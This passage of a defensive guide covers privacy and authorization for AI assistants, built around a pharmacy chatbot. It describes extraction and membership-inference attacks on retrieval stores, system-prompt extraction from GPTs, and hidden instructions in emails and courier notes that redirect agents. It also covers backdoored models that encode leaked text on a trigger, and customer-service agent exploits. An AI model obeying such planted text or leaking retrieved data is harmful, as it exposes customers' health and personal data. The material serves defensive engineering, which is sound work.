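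A search that respects permissions can still lead to a leak later, because the passages it finds stay in the conversation. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that access lists protect the documents but not the text a model has already received from them. The stored conversation therefore needs an owner and an expiry date, and the application should check permissions again before it reuses old passages.

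Caches carry a similar risk. Some applications save the answers to frequent questions to avoid paying for another model call. If the cache looks up answers by the question alone, the answer to Anna's "Where is my order?" will go to the next customer who types the same words. The developer can prevent this by looking up answers by both user and question, or by caching only answers drawn from public pages.

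Even careful developers depend on caches they did not write. In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. The security vendor cside traces this to a bug in the software that connected OpenAI's servers to a cache. A more serious case came to light in October 2026. For about two weeks, replies from GLM-5.3, an open model hosted by the internet company Cloudflare, could include text from other customers' requests.

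Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) attributes the leak to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang, the open-source program running the model. While a model processes a prompt, such programs store intermediate results in the KV cache. To save time, they overwrite old entries without erasing them first. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (2026) explains that Cloudflare had set the model to accept prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, although the cache had room for only 681,280. Cloudflare knew about the difference but assumed that SGLang would reject longer prompts with an error. Instead, 155 replies to such prompts contained other customers' text. According to Baba Aissa's *Chez Cloudflare, un modèle d’IA a renvoyé à certains clients le contenu* (2026), an outside researcher reported the problem on 8 September,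 and Cloudflare fixed it by the next day.

*Securing the Agent* recommends that tenants share a model, since a filter controls what enters each context. Twenty tenants who each need three models can then use three installations instead of sixty. But the paper's guarantee excludes leaks through caches, such as the one at Cloudflare, which a permission filter would not have stopped. Zhang and colleagues prefer to give each department its own model, document store and memory, and to delete the conversation after use. Their separation withstood 92% of attacks in 55 tests, and the remaining weaknesses included wrongly configured credentials and shared logs. Deletion succeeded in only about 77% of 72 tests, which is hard to reconcile with their claim of complete removal. For the pharmacy, a shared model with strict filters is probably reasonable, as long as its tests check the replies for other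 people's data, rather than checking status codes as Cloudflare's did.

### When several people will see the answer

Besides answering questions, many workplace assistants draft emails or edit shared documents that other people read. Those readers may be allowed to see fewer documents than the person who made the request.

*Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, describes an employee, Alice, who asks an assistant to draft a reply to Bob. The assistant searches with Alice's permissions and finds a confidential revenue figure. Her permissions and the filter are both correct, but the draft could reveal the figure to Bob. If Bob's email contained a hidden instruction, the assistant could disguise the figure as a meeting date, and Alice would send the draft without noticing anything wrong.

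The paper argues that the server should check the rights of everyone involved before any passage enters the context. A passage must be open to Alice, Bob and anyone else receiving the email or, in a shared document, to everyone who can read that document. If Alice may read 1,000 documents and Bob 300, but only 200 are open to both, the assistant should draft the reply from those 200. If it needs a passage from any other document, it should ask Alice first. An assistant that sends emails without review should leave that passage out.

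Bhatt and colleagues stress that filters that look for malicious instructions or confidential text catch only some leaks. This check, by contrast, gives the same result every time. It also protects against accidental leaks, such as when an innocent question from Bob happens to bring up the revenue figure.

The rule can be too strict, however, because people may be allowed to know a fact in a file they cannot open. For example, Alice may be free to tell a supplier the delivery date in a contract that the supplier cannot open. People outside the company can open almost nothing, so strict enforcement would leave the assistant with little to use when Alice wants help writing to them. Asking her permission solves this only if the request names the source document, because she would not notice a disguised figure in the finished draft.

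In the pharmacy, the problem arises when a pharmacist joins Anna's chat. The pharmacist may read internal notes about suspected misuse of medicines, but Anna will see whatever the assistant writes in the chat. The search should therefore use only documents that both may read. The pharmacist can look up the notes in a separate window.

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a company's own documents, needs an even stricter rule. A search filter cannot remove what the model has learned, and the model may reveal that content in paraphrase. Bhatt and colleagues would therefore give such a model only to people who may read every document used to train it. Hardly anyone could use a model trained on all the company's documents, while a model trained only on documents open to all staff would learn little that is specific to any team. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning product is designed to balance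 access and usefulness by matching groups of users with the documents they can all read.

### When the permissions are wrong

A permission filter enforces whatever permissions it is given, including mistaken ones. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) explains how this affects Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files. Microsoft says Copilot shows users only material they already have permission to view, but in many companies that is far more than anyone intended, because of public links, sites shared with the whole company and group memberships that nobody has reviewed for years.

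These mistakes used to do less harm because finding the files took patience. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security software for agents, told John that permission systems relied on this effort to deter curious employees, but that it does not deter agents. He said his company had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had it, but he named none. Bhatt and colleagues cite a 2024 news report that Copilot customers had found it could let them read personnel documents and chief executives' emails. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports that two thirds of organisations in a survey by the vendor CoreView had delayed or cancelled Copilot because it might expose confidential data.

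Companies can label emails as confidential and set a policy that keeps Copilot from processing them, but in early 2026 a code error let Copilot Chat summarise labelled emails. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that the bug was discovered on 21 January and affected the Sent and Drafts folders but not the inbox. Microsoft told Windows Report, for its article *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, that the emails were the users' own and that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see.

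According to that account, the error let the assistant process emails it was barred from processing, but it didn't let anyone read emails they weren't allowed to see. This made the incident much less serious than a leak between employees. It also shows the risk of testing too narrowly, because a team that tried the policy only on emails in the inbox would have concluded that it worked.

Retrieval software can't determine who ought to have access to a file, so the company has to review its permissions before it connects a source, starting with everything that all employees can open. An easy test is to log in as an ordinary employee and ask the assistant about salaries, redundancies and disciplinary cases. It also helps to begin with a few well-kept sources and add others after their owners have checked them.

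### What users can work out

Even when permissions are correct, users can sometimes infer private information by combining documents they are allowed to see. Suppose a pharmacy employee may see which branch ordered a rare medicine and, in another system, which addresses that branch delivered to on the same day. Neither list links a patient to the medicine, but together they may reveal who takes it. The employee could compare the lists by hand, but an assistant that searches both systems can do it in seconds.

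Of the 56 works on defences that Xu and colleagues reviewed, only two addressed attackers who piece together unknown content over many queries. One replaces the original documents with an artificial collection that limits what anyone can learn about a single record. The other tracks what a series of answers has revealed. Both do much more than access control, which checks one document at a time.

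Refusals can also leak information. If the assistant replies that Anna's manager lacks permission to open "Redundancies, March", the manager learns that a document about redundancies exists. The reply should be the same whether a document is forbidden or does not exist. Where combining sources is plainly dangerous, the pharmacy can keep them in separate assistants, or have code answer from totals so that the model never receives the individual rows. If a document that a user may read contains more personal data than the answer needs, the pharmacy should reduce the data itself.

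## Reducing the personal data that can leak

A permission filter keeps other customers' records out of Anna's conversation, but it can fail, and even when it works, it lets through every field of each record it permits. The pharmacy can limit the damage by giving the model less personal data. To decide how much is safe, the pharmacy's developers should assume that anything in the model's context may appear in the reply.

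### What the context can give away

The rule covers text that customers are not meant to read, such as the system prompt, tool results and saved memories. In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people customise with instructions and files. They obtained the system prompt of every GPT they tried. The prompts named the internal function that searched the uploaded files, which helped the researchers get at the files. The fix is for the function to check the user's access rights, so that an attacker who learns its name still cannot use it to read files without permission.

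Instructing the model not to repeat anything from its context may not help much. In a test on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, researchers reconstructed 88.9% of the original text with no protection and 87.6% with this instruction in the system prompt. Changing how the model processes the position of each text lowered the figure to 58.0%. With both measures, researchers could still reconstruct 52.3%.

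Tool results are easy to forget because they never appear on the screen. The result of Anna's order look-up, including the name of her tablets, is sent to the model again with each later message. The pharmacy could store only the reply and delete the raw result, then look the order up again if Anna asks more about it. Long-term memory, where an application saves facts about a customer between conversations, can keep such details for much longer, even though the assistant doesn't need to know what Anna takes to find her next parcel.

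### How a document store leaks

A retrieval store can leak personal data without an attack. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives the example of a medical assistant that is asked a general question about the side effects of radiation therapy and includes details from one patient's confidential file in its answer.

In *verbatim extraction*, an attacker gets the model to copy out the passages the search found. A filter can often recognise such a request, because the attacker has to ask for copying in some form. Gradual reconstruction is harder to spot, because the attacker asks questions that look ordinary and pieces together the answers, each of which reveals a little, usually in the model's own words. In *Silent Leaks*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) collected the contents of document stores this way.

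*Membership inference* reveals whether a particular document or person's record is in the store. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) distinguishes this from extraction, which recovers the content. According to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), answers tend to be more accurate and consistent when the store contains the document. *E-MIA* (2026) points out that an attacker can use such differences even if the system never discloses any text verbatim. Membership inference harms nobody if the store holds the pharmacy's help pages, but if it holds the records of everyone who takes HIV medication, a person's presence in it reveals their diagnosis.

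In *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection*, Yao, Rabbani and Li (2026) ran the E-MIA attack against unprotected retrieval systems. The leakage rate was 28% for a collection of emails from the energy company Enron and 99.6% for cases from the European Court of Human Rights. It was below 1% for the same models without the documents. The pharmacy can avoid most of this risk by fetching each customer's record by account number, as the previous section recommended, because an attacker then has no shared index of patients to probe.

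### The extraction studies of 2024

Two studies from 2024 showed that document stores leak this way. In *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built one store from about 200,000 patient-doctor conversations and another from 500,000 Enron emails. They connected the stores to GPT-3.5 and two Llama models and retrieved two documents per question. They wrote each prompt to steer the search towards certain material and then make the model repeat it.

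Attacks were considerably more successful when the attacker knew what to look for. With GPT-3.5 and the medical store, 115 of 250 prompts on random topics produced a reply that copied at least 20 tokens in a row, compared with 183 of 250 prompts that named particular diseases. The researchers recovered 148 conversations about those diseases using the disease prompts.

Qi, Zhang and colleagues tested products as well as research set-ups. In March 2024 they picked 25 GPTs at random and obtained text from the files of all of them, 17 with the first query and the rest with the second. The GPTs had refused a cruder version of the request, so their training against such attacks gave some protection but did not stop the leaks.

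The researchers then sent 100 queries to each of two GPTs. From one they recovered about 41% of a 77,000-word novel, and from the other 3% of a collection of Wikipedia articles with 1,569,000 words. The second result sounds much safer, but it is the larger leak, at roughly 50,000 words against 32,000. A low percentage of a big store can still be a lot of people's data. (The novel was a Harry Potter book that the model had probably seen in training, so the two cases are not fully comparable.)

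Studies disagree about whether retrieving more text increases leakage. Zeng and colleagues found little extra leakage when they raised the number of documents from one to four, and suggested that their models could not repeat such long contexts. Qi, Zhang and colleagues found that more text could be extracted when more was retrieved, and that the large models that copied best were more accurate than the small models that copied best. Today's models handle long contexts far better than those in either study, so the finding that leakage increases is probably the better guide. However, all the models tested are old, so the success rates are weak evidence about current products.

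### Newer tests of attacks and defences

*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks under the same conditions, with four defences and four sets of documents. One defence used a language model to reject questions with suspicious intent. It stopped most attacks but not the one from *Silent Leaks*, whose questions contain nothing suspicious.

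Another defence discarded passages whose similarity to the question fell below a threshold. The researchers measured how many different passages each attack found, as a share of all the passages retrieved. The threshold cut this share from 60.9% to 24.0% for the attack that explored the store most widely, but the share rose from 24.5% to 31.3% for the attack that used ordinary-looking questions. This suggests that the defence gave little protection against the second attack, although the rise need not mean that more data leaked, since a threshold also reduces the total number of passages retrieved. A strict enough threshold stopped nearly every attack but also discarded much of the material that honest users needed.

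The other two defences told the model to withhold private information or to summarise the passages instead of repeating them. Both reduced copying across most attacks. Instructions worked better here than in the 2024 test, perhaps because the wording and the models were different. This is a reason to include such an instruction, but not to rely on it. Zeng and colleagues had found that summarising roughly halved the leakage from random prompts but did little against targeted ones. With the Enron emails, it increased the number of personal details that leaked. A summary keeps what is relevant to the question, including somebody's phone number if that is what the user asked for.

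*SoK* reviewed 72 papers on privacy in retrieval and found that 56% were mainly about attacks and 36% mainly about defences. None of the papers tested several defences in sequence, although most security advice recommends it. The review also scored each defence from 0 to 1 on how thoroughly researchers had tested it, which doesn't show whether it works. The score counted published code, tests on more than one dataset and discussion of running costs. Anonymising stored documents scored 0.23, despite being one of the most discussed ideas. Using synthetic data in the vector database scored 0.67, but that score is based on a single paper.

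### Leaks from training data are a different problem

A model can also reveal personal data that it memorised during training. The pharmacy's permission filters do not prevent this, because the data are in the model and not in any document it retrieves.

Retrieval seems to reduce leaks of personal information from training data. Zeng and colleagues extracted 245 real email addresses with 5,000 prompts from an older model whose training data included the Enron emails. When they added Wikipedia passages to each prompt, they extracted only 2.

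Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, tested whether this protection lasts through a conversation. They used three open models trained on the Enron emails, and a Wikipedia store that they had checked for Enron contact details. Each condition had 200 conversations of ten turns, repeated with three random seeds. They counted an address or phone number only if it was absent from everything the model had received at that turn. This excluded the 29% to 53% of raw matches in their main experiment that could have been copied from the input.

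Retrieval reduced leakage by 74% to 83% when the application cleared the history before each turn, but by only 26% to 38% when it kept the whole conversation. With retrieval on, keeping the history multiplied leakage by 3.6 to 4.9. Keeping just one previous turn caused about as much leakage as keeping the full history. The largest model disclosed an average of 1.16 real contact details per conversation with the history and 0.33 without it.

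With the history cleared, random passages of the same length as the retrieved ones produced at least 91% of the reduction, so it came mainly from adding text, whether or not the text was relevant. A developer should therefore not count retrieval as a privacy measure. Khaderi and colleagues also warn that the model may have guessed some of the matching addresses, since many Enron addresses follow the pattern of first name, dot, last name.

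These results do not measure how often a conversation leaks documents from the pharmacy's own store. They come from older models without chat training and a store that contained nothing private. Clearing the history would also make the assistant much less useful, because Anna could not ask "When will it arrive?" after asking about a parcel. Unless the pharmacy trains a model on its own records, its effort is better spent on the data it puts in the context.

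### Comparing the defences

*SoK* divides leaks by where they begin: the stored documents, the vector database, the retrieved passages, the answer, or the user's prompts. A defence near the start of this path protects every later stage but may make the search worse. A defence near the end doesn't affect the search, but by then the personal data have already passed through several systems.

| Defence | What it removes | What it costs or misses |
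|---|---|---|
| Not storing the data | Every later leak of those data | The assistant cannot answer questions that need them |
| Returning selected fields | The parts of a record that the question does not need | Separate code for each kind of question |
| Redaction before indexing | Names and numbers that a detector recognises | Missed identifiers, poorer search, people identifiable from what remains |
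| Synthetic documents | The real records | No answers about a real customer's order |
| Output filter | Recognisable personal data in the draft reply | Paraphrased or disguised data |
| Changed decoding | Some verbatim copying | No protection for many passages; needs control over how the model picks words |
| Differential privacy | Most of the influence of any single record | Less accurate answers, and none that depend on one person's record |

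The table does not include running the model on the company's own servers, although *SoK* found it among the most frequently proposed measures. Self-hosting keeps personal data away from an outside provider but does not stop the model from showing that data to the wrong customer.

### Storing less and returning fewer fields

The most reliable way to prevent an assistant from leaking personal data is not to give it access to that data. The pharmacy can withhold old prescriptions and scanned letters, because the assistant doesn't need them for any of its three jobs.

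When the assistant needs a record, code can return only selected fields. The order look-up, for example, could return just the delivery status and expected date. If Anna asks which tablets she ordered, a second function can fetch the name of the medicine. A delivery question then cannot expose her medicine or address, whatever goes wrong later in the conversation. Leaving out the courier's note also removes one source of outside text. The developers have to anticipate what customers will ask, but this is manageable because the assistant has so few jobs.

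Personal data is harder to remove from documents written as prose. In an example from *RAGLeak* (2026), a user asks for the dates of a golf championship, and the search returns an Enron email that contains the dates along with several email addresses, a street address, and telephone, fax and mobile numbers. The company could extract the useful facts from such documents and index only those.

When an application extracts facts from documents, the choice of facts matters, because a compact record with the wrong fields is worse for privacy than a rambling one. Qi, Sahu and colleagues found that turning documents into short statements linking two things, such as a patient and a diagnosis, increased the private information an attack obtained per token.

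### What European law requires of the pharmacy

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes this restraint a legal duty. Article 5 requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose, a principle called *data minimisation*. Article 25 requires companies to build this principle into the design and default settings of their systems. A look-up that returns the name of a medicine to answer a question about a parcel is hard to defend under that standard. Article 5 also limits how long a company may keep personal data, so the stored conversations need a deletion date.

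The rules for health data are stricter. Article 9 prohibits the use of health data unless a specific exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or the provision of health care under a professional bound by secrecy. Even the pharmacy's ordinary delivery records can fall under this rule. In October 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about a German pharmacy that sold through Amazon. It held that the details customers enter when ordering pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription.

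Most of what the pharmacy's order look-up returns is therefore probably health data. The pharmacy needs a legal ground for each purpose, so an exception that allows it to dispense Anna's medicine does not automatically allow it to reuse her conversations to improve the assistant. It will probably also have to formally assess the privacy risks before release, because Article 35 requires this for large-scale use of health data. The inventory of sources, tools and worst outcomes is a good start on that assessment.

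### Redaction and what it leaves behind

Redaction replaces names, phone numbers and other identifiers with blanks or labels before a document enters the index. A detector has to find them first, and even a good one leaves a surprising amount. Suppose the pharmacy's old support messages contain 50,000 identifiers and the detector finds 98% of them. It misses

50,000 × 0.02 = 1,000.

If those identifiers are spread over 10,000 messages, five in each, and the misses occur at random, about 960 of the messages (1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%) still contain at least one identifier, although the pharmacy now believes they are clean.

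A second detector with the same accuracy would reduce the 1,000 to 20 if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Their mistakes are usually related, because most detectors have trouble with misspelled names and unusual formats. A detector can also remove too much. If it mistakes "Addison" in "Addison's disease" for a person's name and removes it, the search may no longer find the document when a pharmacist needs it.

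Removing every name would still not make the records anonymous. Suppose the pharmacy has 200,000 customers, spread evenly over 400 postal districts, 70 years of birth and two sexes. On average,

200,000 ÷ (400 × 70 × 2) ≈ 3.6

customers share the same combination of all three. A neighbour is likely to know all three facts about someone. If the neighbour also saw a delivery arrive in a week when one customer in ten received a parcel, there will usually be only one matching record, and the rest of it shows what that person takes.

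Free text can be even more revealing. *Privacy-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a passage from a medical conversation in which a 25-year-old describes a curved spine that their parents noticed when the patient was seven. The passage contains no name or identifying number, so a tool that detects identifiers would not flag it, but a relative or former classmate might well recognise the patient. Yao and colleagues make a similar objection to masking, that the private part of a text can be a whole sentence or paragraph.

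Under the GDPR, too, information remains personal data if someone could identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used. Replacing Anna's name with a customer number does not change the pharmacy's duties, because the pharmacy can look the number up.

### Synthetic documents and output filters

Some developers replace the real documents with synthetic ones, which a model writes to resemble the originals. For the pharmacy, these are most useful before launch, when developers need realistic records for testing. They cannot replace the live order database, because customers need real order records to track their parcels. Yao and colleagues cite earlier research showing that synthetic data alone do not fully prevent leakage, because the model that writes them may repeat parts of the originals.

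An output filter checks the draft reply before the customer sees it. The server can compare every address, phone number and order number in the draft with those on Anna's account and the pharmacy's own, and hold back any that match neither. This would catch the other Anna's address even if the search filter had failed. It would also let Anna find out where her parcel is going, which a filter that blocked all addresses would prevent.

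Such a filter works only on data it can recognise. *RAGLeak* describes models that somebody has tampered with before the developer downloads them. These models answer normally until a hidden trigger appears in the conversation, and then write the retrieved text in a disguised form that the attacker can decode. In the golf example, the attacker recovered most of the contact details in the email, with a few wrong characters. A filter searching for phone numbers would probably have found none in the disguised version. Paraphrased health information is also hard to detect because a phrase like "the tablets you take for your thyroid" contains no identifier.

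### Adding noise while the model writes

Decoding is the step in which software picks each next token. *Privacy-Aware Decoding* adds random noise to the model's scores for possible tokens, which makes the model less likely to keep copying a passage word for word. It adds little noise where the model strongly favours one token and more where the choice is uncertain.

Wang, Huang and colleagues tested the method with extraction prompts on two older models and three sets of documents. The table shows how much the method reduced the number of prompts that led to verbatim copying.

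| Documents | Pythia-6.9B | Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HealthCareMagic (medical conversations) | 52% | 29% |
| iCliniq (medical conversations) | 28% | 52% |
| Enron emails | 4% | 38% |

The adaptive method prevented about half of the copying at best, and almost none in one case. It did only one to seven percentage points better than adding the same amount of noise everywhere, depending on the model and documents.

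The method's central assumption is also doubtful for this kind of leak. When a model copies a phone number from its context, it can assign the next digit a probability close to 100%, and the method adds the least noise when the probability is that high. The replies stayed fluent by the researchers' measure, but a reply with one wrong digit in an order number would read just as well. The pharmacy probably could not use the method, because it requires the model's scores for every token, which companies that rent out models seldom provide.

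### Differential privacy

The noise in *Privacy-Aware Decoding* is based on *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what a system reveals. Take two collections of documents, *D* and *D′*, that differ in a single record. A randomised system *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs *S*,

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

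The number ε is the privacy budget, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing Anna's record can raise the probability of any answer by a factor of at most about 1.1, apart from that allowance. An observer can then learn almost nothing about whether her record is present, whatever attack they use. No other defence in the table gives this kind of guarantee.

The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, at 10 it is about 22,000, and at 20 it is about 485 million. The guarantee also covers only the number of records set in its definition. If Anna appears in five documents and the system protects one document at a time, the effective ε for her is five times as large.

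*Privacy-Aware Decoding* gives only part of this guarantee, because it covers only the tokens that received extra noise. The amount of noise also depends on the private text, so the reported ε describes the noise in a particular run and is not a limit for every possible input. Setting the budget parameter to 0.05 or lower stopped copying completely but made the output unusable.

Yao and colleagues measured how stronger privacy guarantees affect answer quality. One method combined answers based on 50 separate subsets of the documents. With the court cases and Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a privacy budget of ε = 1 reduced leakage from 21.3% to 2.8%, while the answer-quality score fell from 97 to 88 out of 100. With an even smaller Llama model, a looser budget of ε = 5 reduced leakage from 38% to 2%, but the quality score fell from 97 to 44. The loss of answer quality therefore depends heavily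 on the model.

At ε = 20, the Qwen system still leaked only 3.3%. Its noise was enough to limit leakage from the attacks tested, but at this setting there is practically no mathematical guarantee that it would withstand a better attack.

The researchers' own method offers no guarantee. It compresses all the embeddings with the same secret random matrix. This slightly changes which passages the search finds. On the Qwen test, the method scored 95 for quality with 2.1% leakage. But any passage the search selects still enters the context in full, and the model can copy it, so a company should be reluctant to rely on this method for health records.

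A more basic problem with using differential privacy in the pharmacy's assistant is that the answer to "Where is my order?" must depend entirely on one customer's record, which differential privacy is designed to prevent. It suits questions about many people at once. If the pharmacy's managers want to know how many customers asked about late deliveries of a rare medicine last month, code can add a little noise to the total before anyone sees it, so that a count of one does not point to a patient.

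## Checking whom the assistant is acting for

Giving the model less personal data limits what it can reveal. But the pharmacy's assistant can also change addresses and issue refunds, so the application has to establish who is asking. If it does this badly, a stranger can use the assistant's own access, which is usually much wider than any customer's.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a *confused deputy* when it has broad rights and someone who lacks those rights gets it to use them. The name comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which described an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers.

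Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and the company kept its billing records. One user named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it with debugging output.

Hardy found no lasting fix inside the compiler. The compiler could reject the billing file as an output file, but the directory held other sensitive files. It could reject the whole directory, but some users had a right to write there. He concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, and no way to state which one it was using. His remedy was a *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it. Users would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and they could give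 only capabilities they already had.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) expresses the failure in symbols. Let **R** be the set of permitted pairs, each made up of a user or program and a resource it may access. An agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a target for which

(user, target) ∉ **R** but (agent, target) ∈ **R**.

The agent has permission, but the user who started the task does not. Code can prevent this by requiring both pairs to be in **R**.

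Language models make the problem worse. The compiler treated the same file name the same way every time, whereas an agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on the prompt, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. The fix therefore belongs in the software around the model, and it can work much as Hardy proposed.

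### One address change in two designs

Suppose a stranger finds Anna's name and order number on a discarded parcel label. He opens the pharmacy's chat, says he is Anna and asks for her next parcel to go to a new address.

If the tool runs under a service account, it can probably edit every customer's address. It needs an account number and a new address, and the model supplies both after finding the account through the order number. The database checks the service account's rights, which are sufficient, and saves the change. The log records an address change by the assistant, which happens many times a day. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, warns that such logs look legitimate and delay detection.

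With *delegated identity*, the assistant has no standing access to customer accounts. It borrows the authority of the customer who has logged in, for one job and a short time:

1. Anna logs in, and the server stores her account number in the session. A visitor who has not logged in can only ask about help pages.
2. When Anna asks to change an address, the server obtains an access token, a signed digital pass. It covers address changes on her account and expires after five minutes. The token never enters the model's context.
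3. The model returns a tool call with the new address and a choice from a list of Anna's open parcels. Code adds the account number.
4. The delivery service checks the token, and checks that the parcel is Anna's and has not left the warehouse.
5. The website displays the new address and asks Anna for a code, which the server has sent to the phone number already on her account.
6. The service saves the change and records that the assistant acted for Anna.

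The stranger now can't redirect Anna's parcels without her login. If he logs in with his own account, he can redirect only his own parcels, whatever he tells the model. The same design also guards against accidental mix-ups, such as the one with the other Anna's record, because the tool has no field for an account number.

The list in step 3 follows the recommendation in OpenAI's guide that developers define functions so that an invalid request cannot be expressed. The list also resembles Hardy's capability, because the model can choose only from what the code has already given it.

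With 200,000 customers and three jobs, the service account can perform

200,000 × 3 = 600,000

combinations of job and account. Anna's token permits one.

Some legitimate requests don't fit this pattern. If Anna orders for her mother, the pharmacy needs to verify that she may do so and record the permission. Code can then check that record, so her access doesn't depend on how the model responds to her claim. A nightly job has no logged-in user, so it needs a service account with rights limited to that job.

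Delegated identity also doesn't protect Anna from misuse of her own rights. If a courier's note contains an instruction to redirect her parcel and the model follows it, the request carries her token and passes every check up to step 5, where she can notice the strange address. David C passes on a stricter rule: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. After reading a courier's note, the assistant would lose the address tool until it restarted without the note.

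Information about what the user authorised can also get lost when one agent passes work to another. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message requests a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user had permitted only reading. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) therefore requires the authority at every step to be traceable to permission granted by a human.

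The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out redirecting somebody's medicine. A cautious pharmacy could have customers change their address through an ordinary form in their account, and the assistant could link to it. This would take Anna a few extra clicks.

### Customer service agents at DEF CON 34

In August 2026, Inti De Ceukelaire of Intigriti, a company that runs rewards programmes for reporting security flaws, presented research on flaws in AI customer service agents at the hacker conference DEF CON 34. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026) write in *Hacking AI customer service agents* that reporting these flaws earned over $50,000 in rewards in a few weekends, without automated scanning tools. The rewards are good evidence that companies took the flaws seriously, but they don't show how common the flaws are, because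 companies pay only for attacks that work.

Some assistants that answered email trusted the stated sender, which anyone can forge. Assistants with account tools could then disclose a customer's data or act on the account, and sometimes the attacker also received the reply. Authenticating the email did not always help, because the check and the assistant could read different parts of the message and identify different senders. Even a genuine email is weak evidence of what a customer wants, since automatic replies can repeat someone else's words. The fix is to let an email start a request but never authorise one. The assistant can answer general questions and ask the customer to log in for anything else.

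In another case, two programs applied different rules to the attacker's email address, which was unusual but valid. The mail system ignored part of the address, but the account service acted on that part and returned another customer's profile. To prevent this, code should *normalise* the address (convert it to one standard form) when it first arrives, and give every later program the result. The code that calls the account service should also pass the address as a separate value instead of pasting it into a larger request. Developers prevent SQL injection in the same way.

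Limits on attempts could also be bypassed. One assistant required a one-time code before changing a phone number and allowed only a few guesses, but the count was tied to the exact text of the email address, so spelling the same address differently restarted it. On some telephone lines, a caller could hang up and try again. Some lines identified callers by their phone number, which can be faked, and others required details such as the last four digits of a US Social Security number. De Ceukelaire took over one account by guessing those digits.

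Four digits allow 10,000 combinations. If an account locks after five wrong guesses in total, an attacker has a 0.05% chance (5 ÷ 10,000) of succeeding. If each call allows five guesses and calls are unlimited, the attacker is certain to succeed within 2,000 calls. The pharmacy therefore needs a single count of wrong guesses for each account, shared by chat, email and telephone.

Most of the protection against the address trick comes from the shared counter. Generating a new code for each attempt, which Ayoub and De Ceukelaire think makes the trick futile, helps less. If the code changes every time, 10,000 guesses still have about a 63% chance of success against four digits (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) and about a 1% chance against six.

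An attacker could also forge an earlier approval. Email replies normally quote previous messages, and one support console displayed quoted text as if it were part of the real conversation. A customer could invent a message in which staff approved a $4,200 refund, and the agent would act on it. The company should store each approval as a database record with the employee, the order and the amount, and the refund code should check only that record. If an employee must approve the refund, the screen should show the amount and the recipient, because Ayoub and De Ceukelaire found that a person and a model can see different contents in the same email.

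Eurostar's chatbot trusted the history sent by the browser and also did not verify conversation identifiers, according to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe support systems whose predictable conversation numbers let outsiders send messages into other customers' conversations. The server should check that the sender of each message belongs to the conversation.

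Finally, some assistants treated comments by users as company policy. The program that collected pages for the search index accepted anything on the company's website, including its community forum. A comment there advertised a discount code that did not exist, and the assistant cited it to customers. The citation looked to staff like any other internal document. The index should accept pages based on who wrote them, not which website they are on.

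Most of these flaws are older than language models, like the weaknesses in the advisories that Shifat and colleagues examined. The assistant makes them easier to reach because it connects an email or a chat window to functions that only employees could use before. Most of the repairs are old too. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proposes a monitor outside the model to check every operation that moves data, and describes the underlying machinery as classical. The invented approval and the planted comment depend partly on how a model reads text, but ordinary code can still stop the refund.

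### Customers who cannot log in

Delegated identity requires the customer to log in first, so it doesn't work for someone who has forgotten their password. Account recovery is the hardest task to give an assistant safely, as Meta found in 2026 with a support tool for locked-out Instagram users.

The tool could send password reset links by email. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), the system failed to check that the address a person supplied matched the one on the account, so strangers received reset links for other people's accounts. They could then log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

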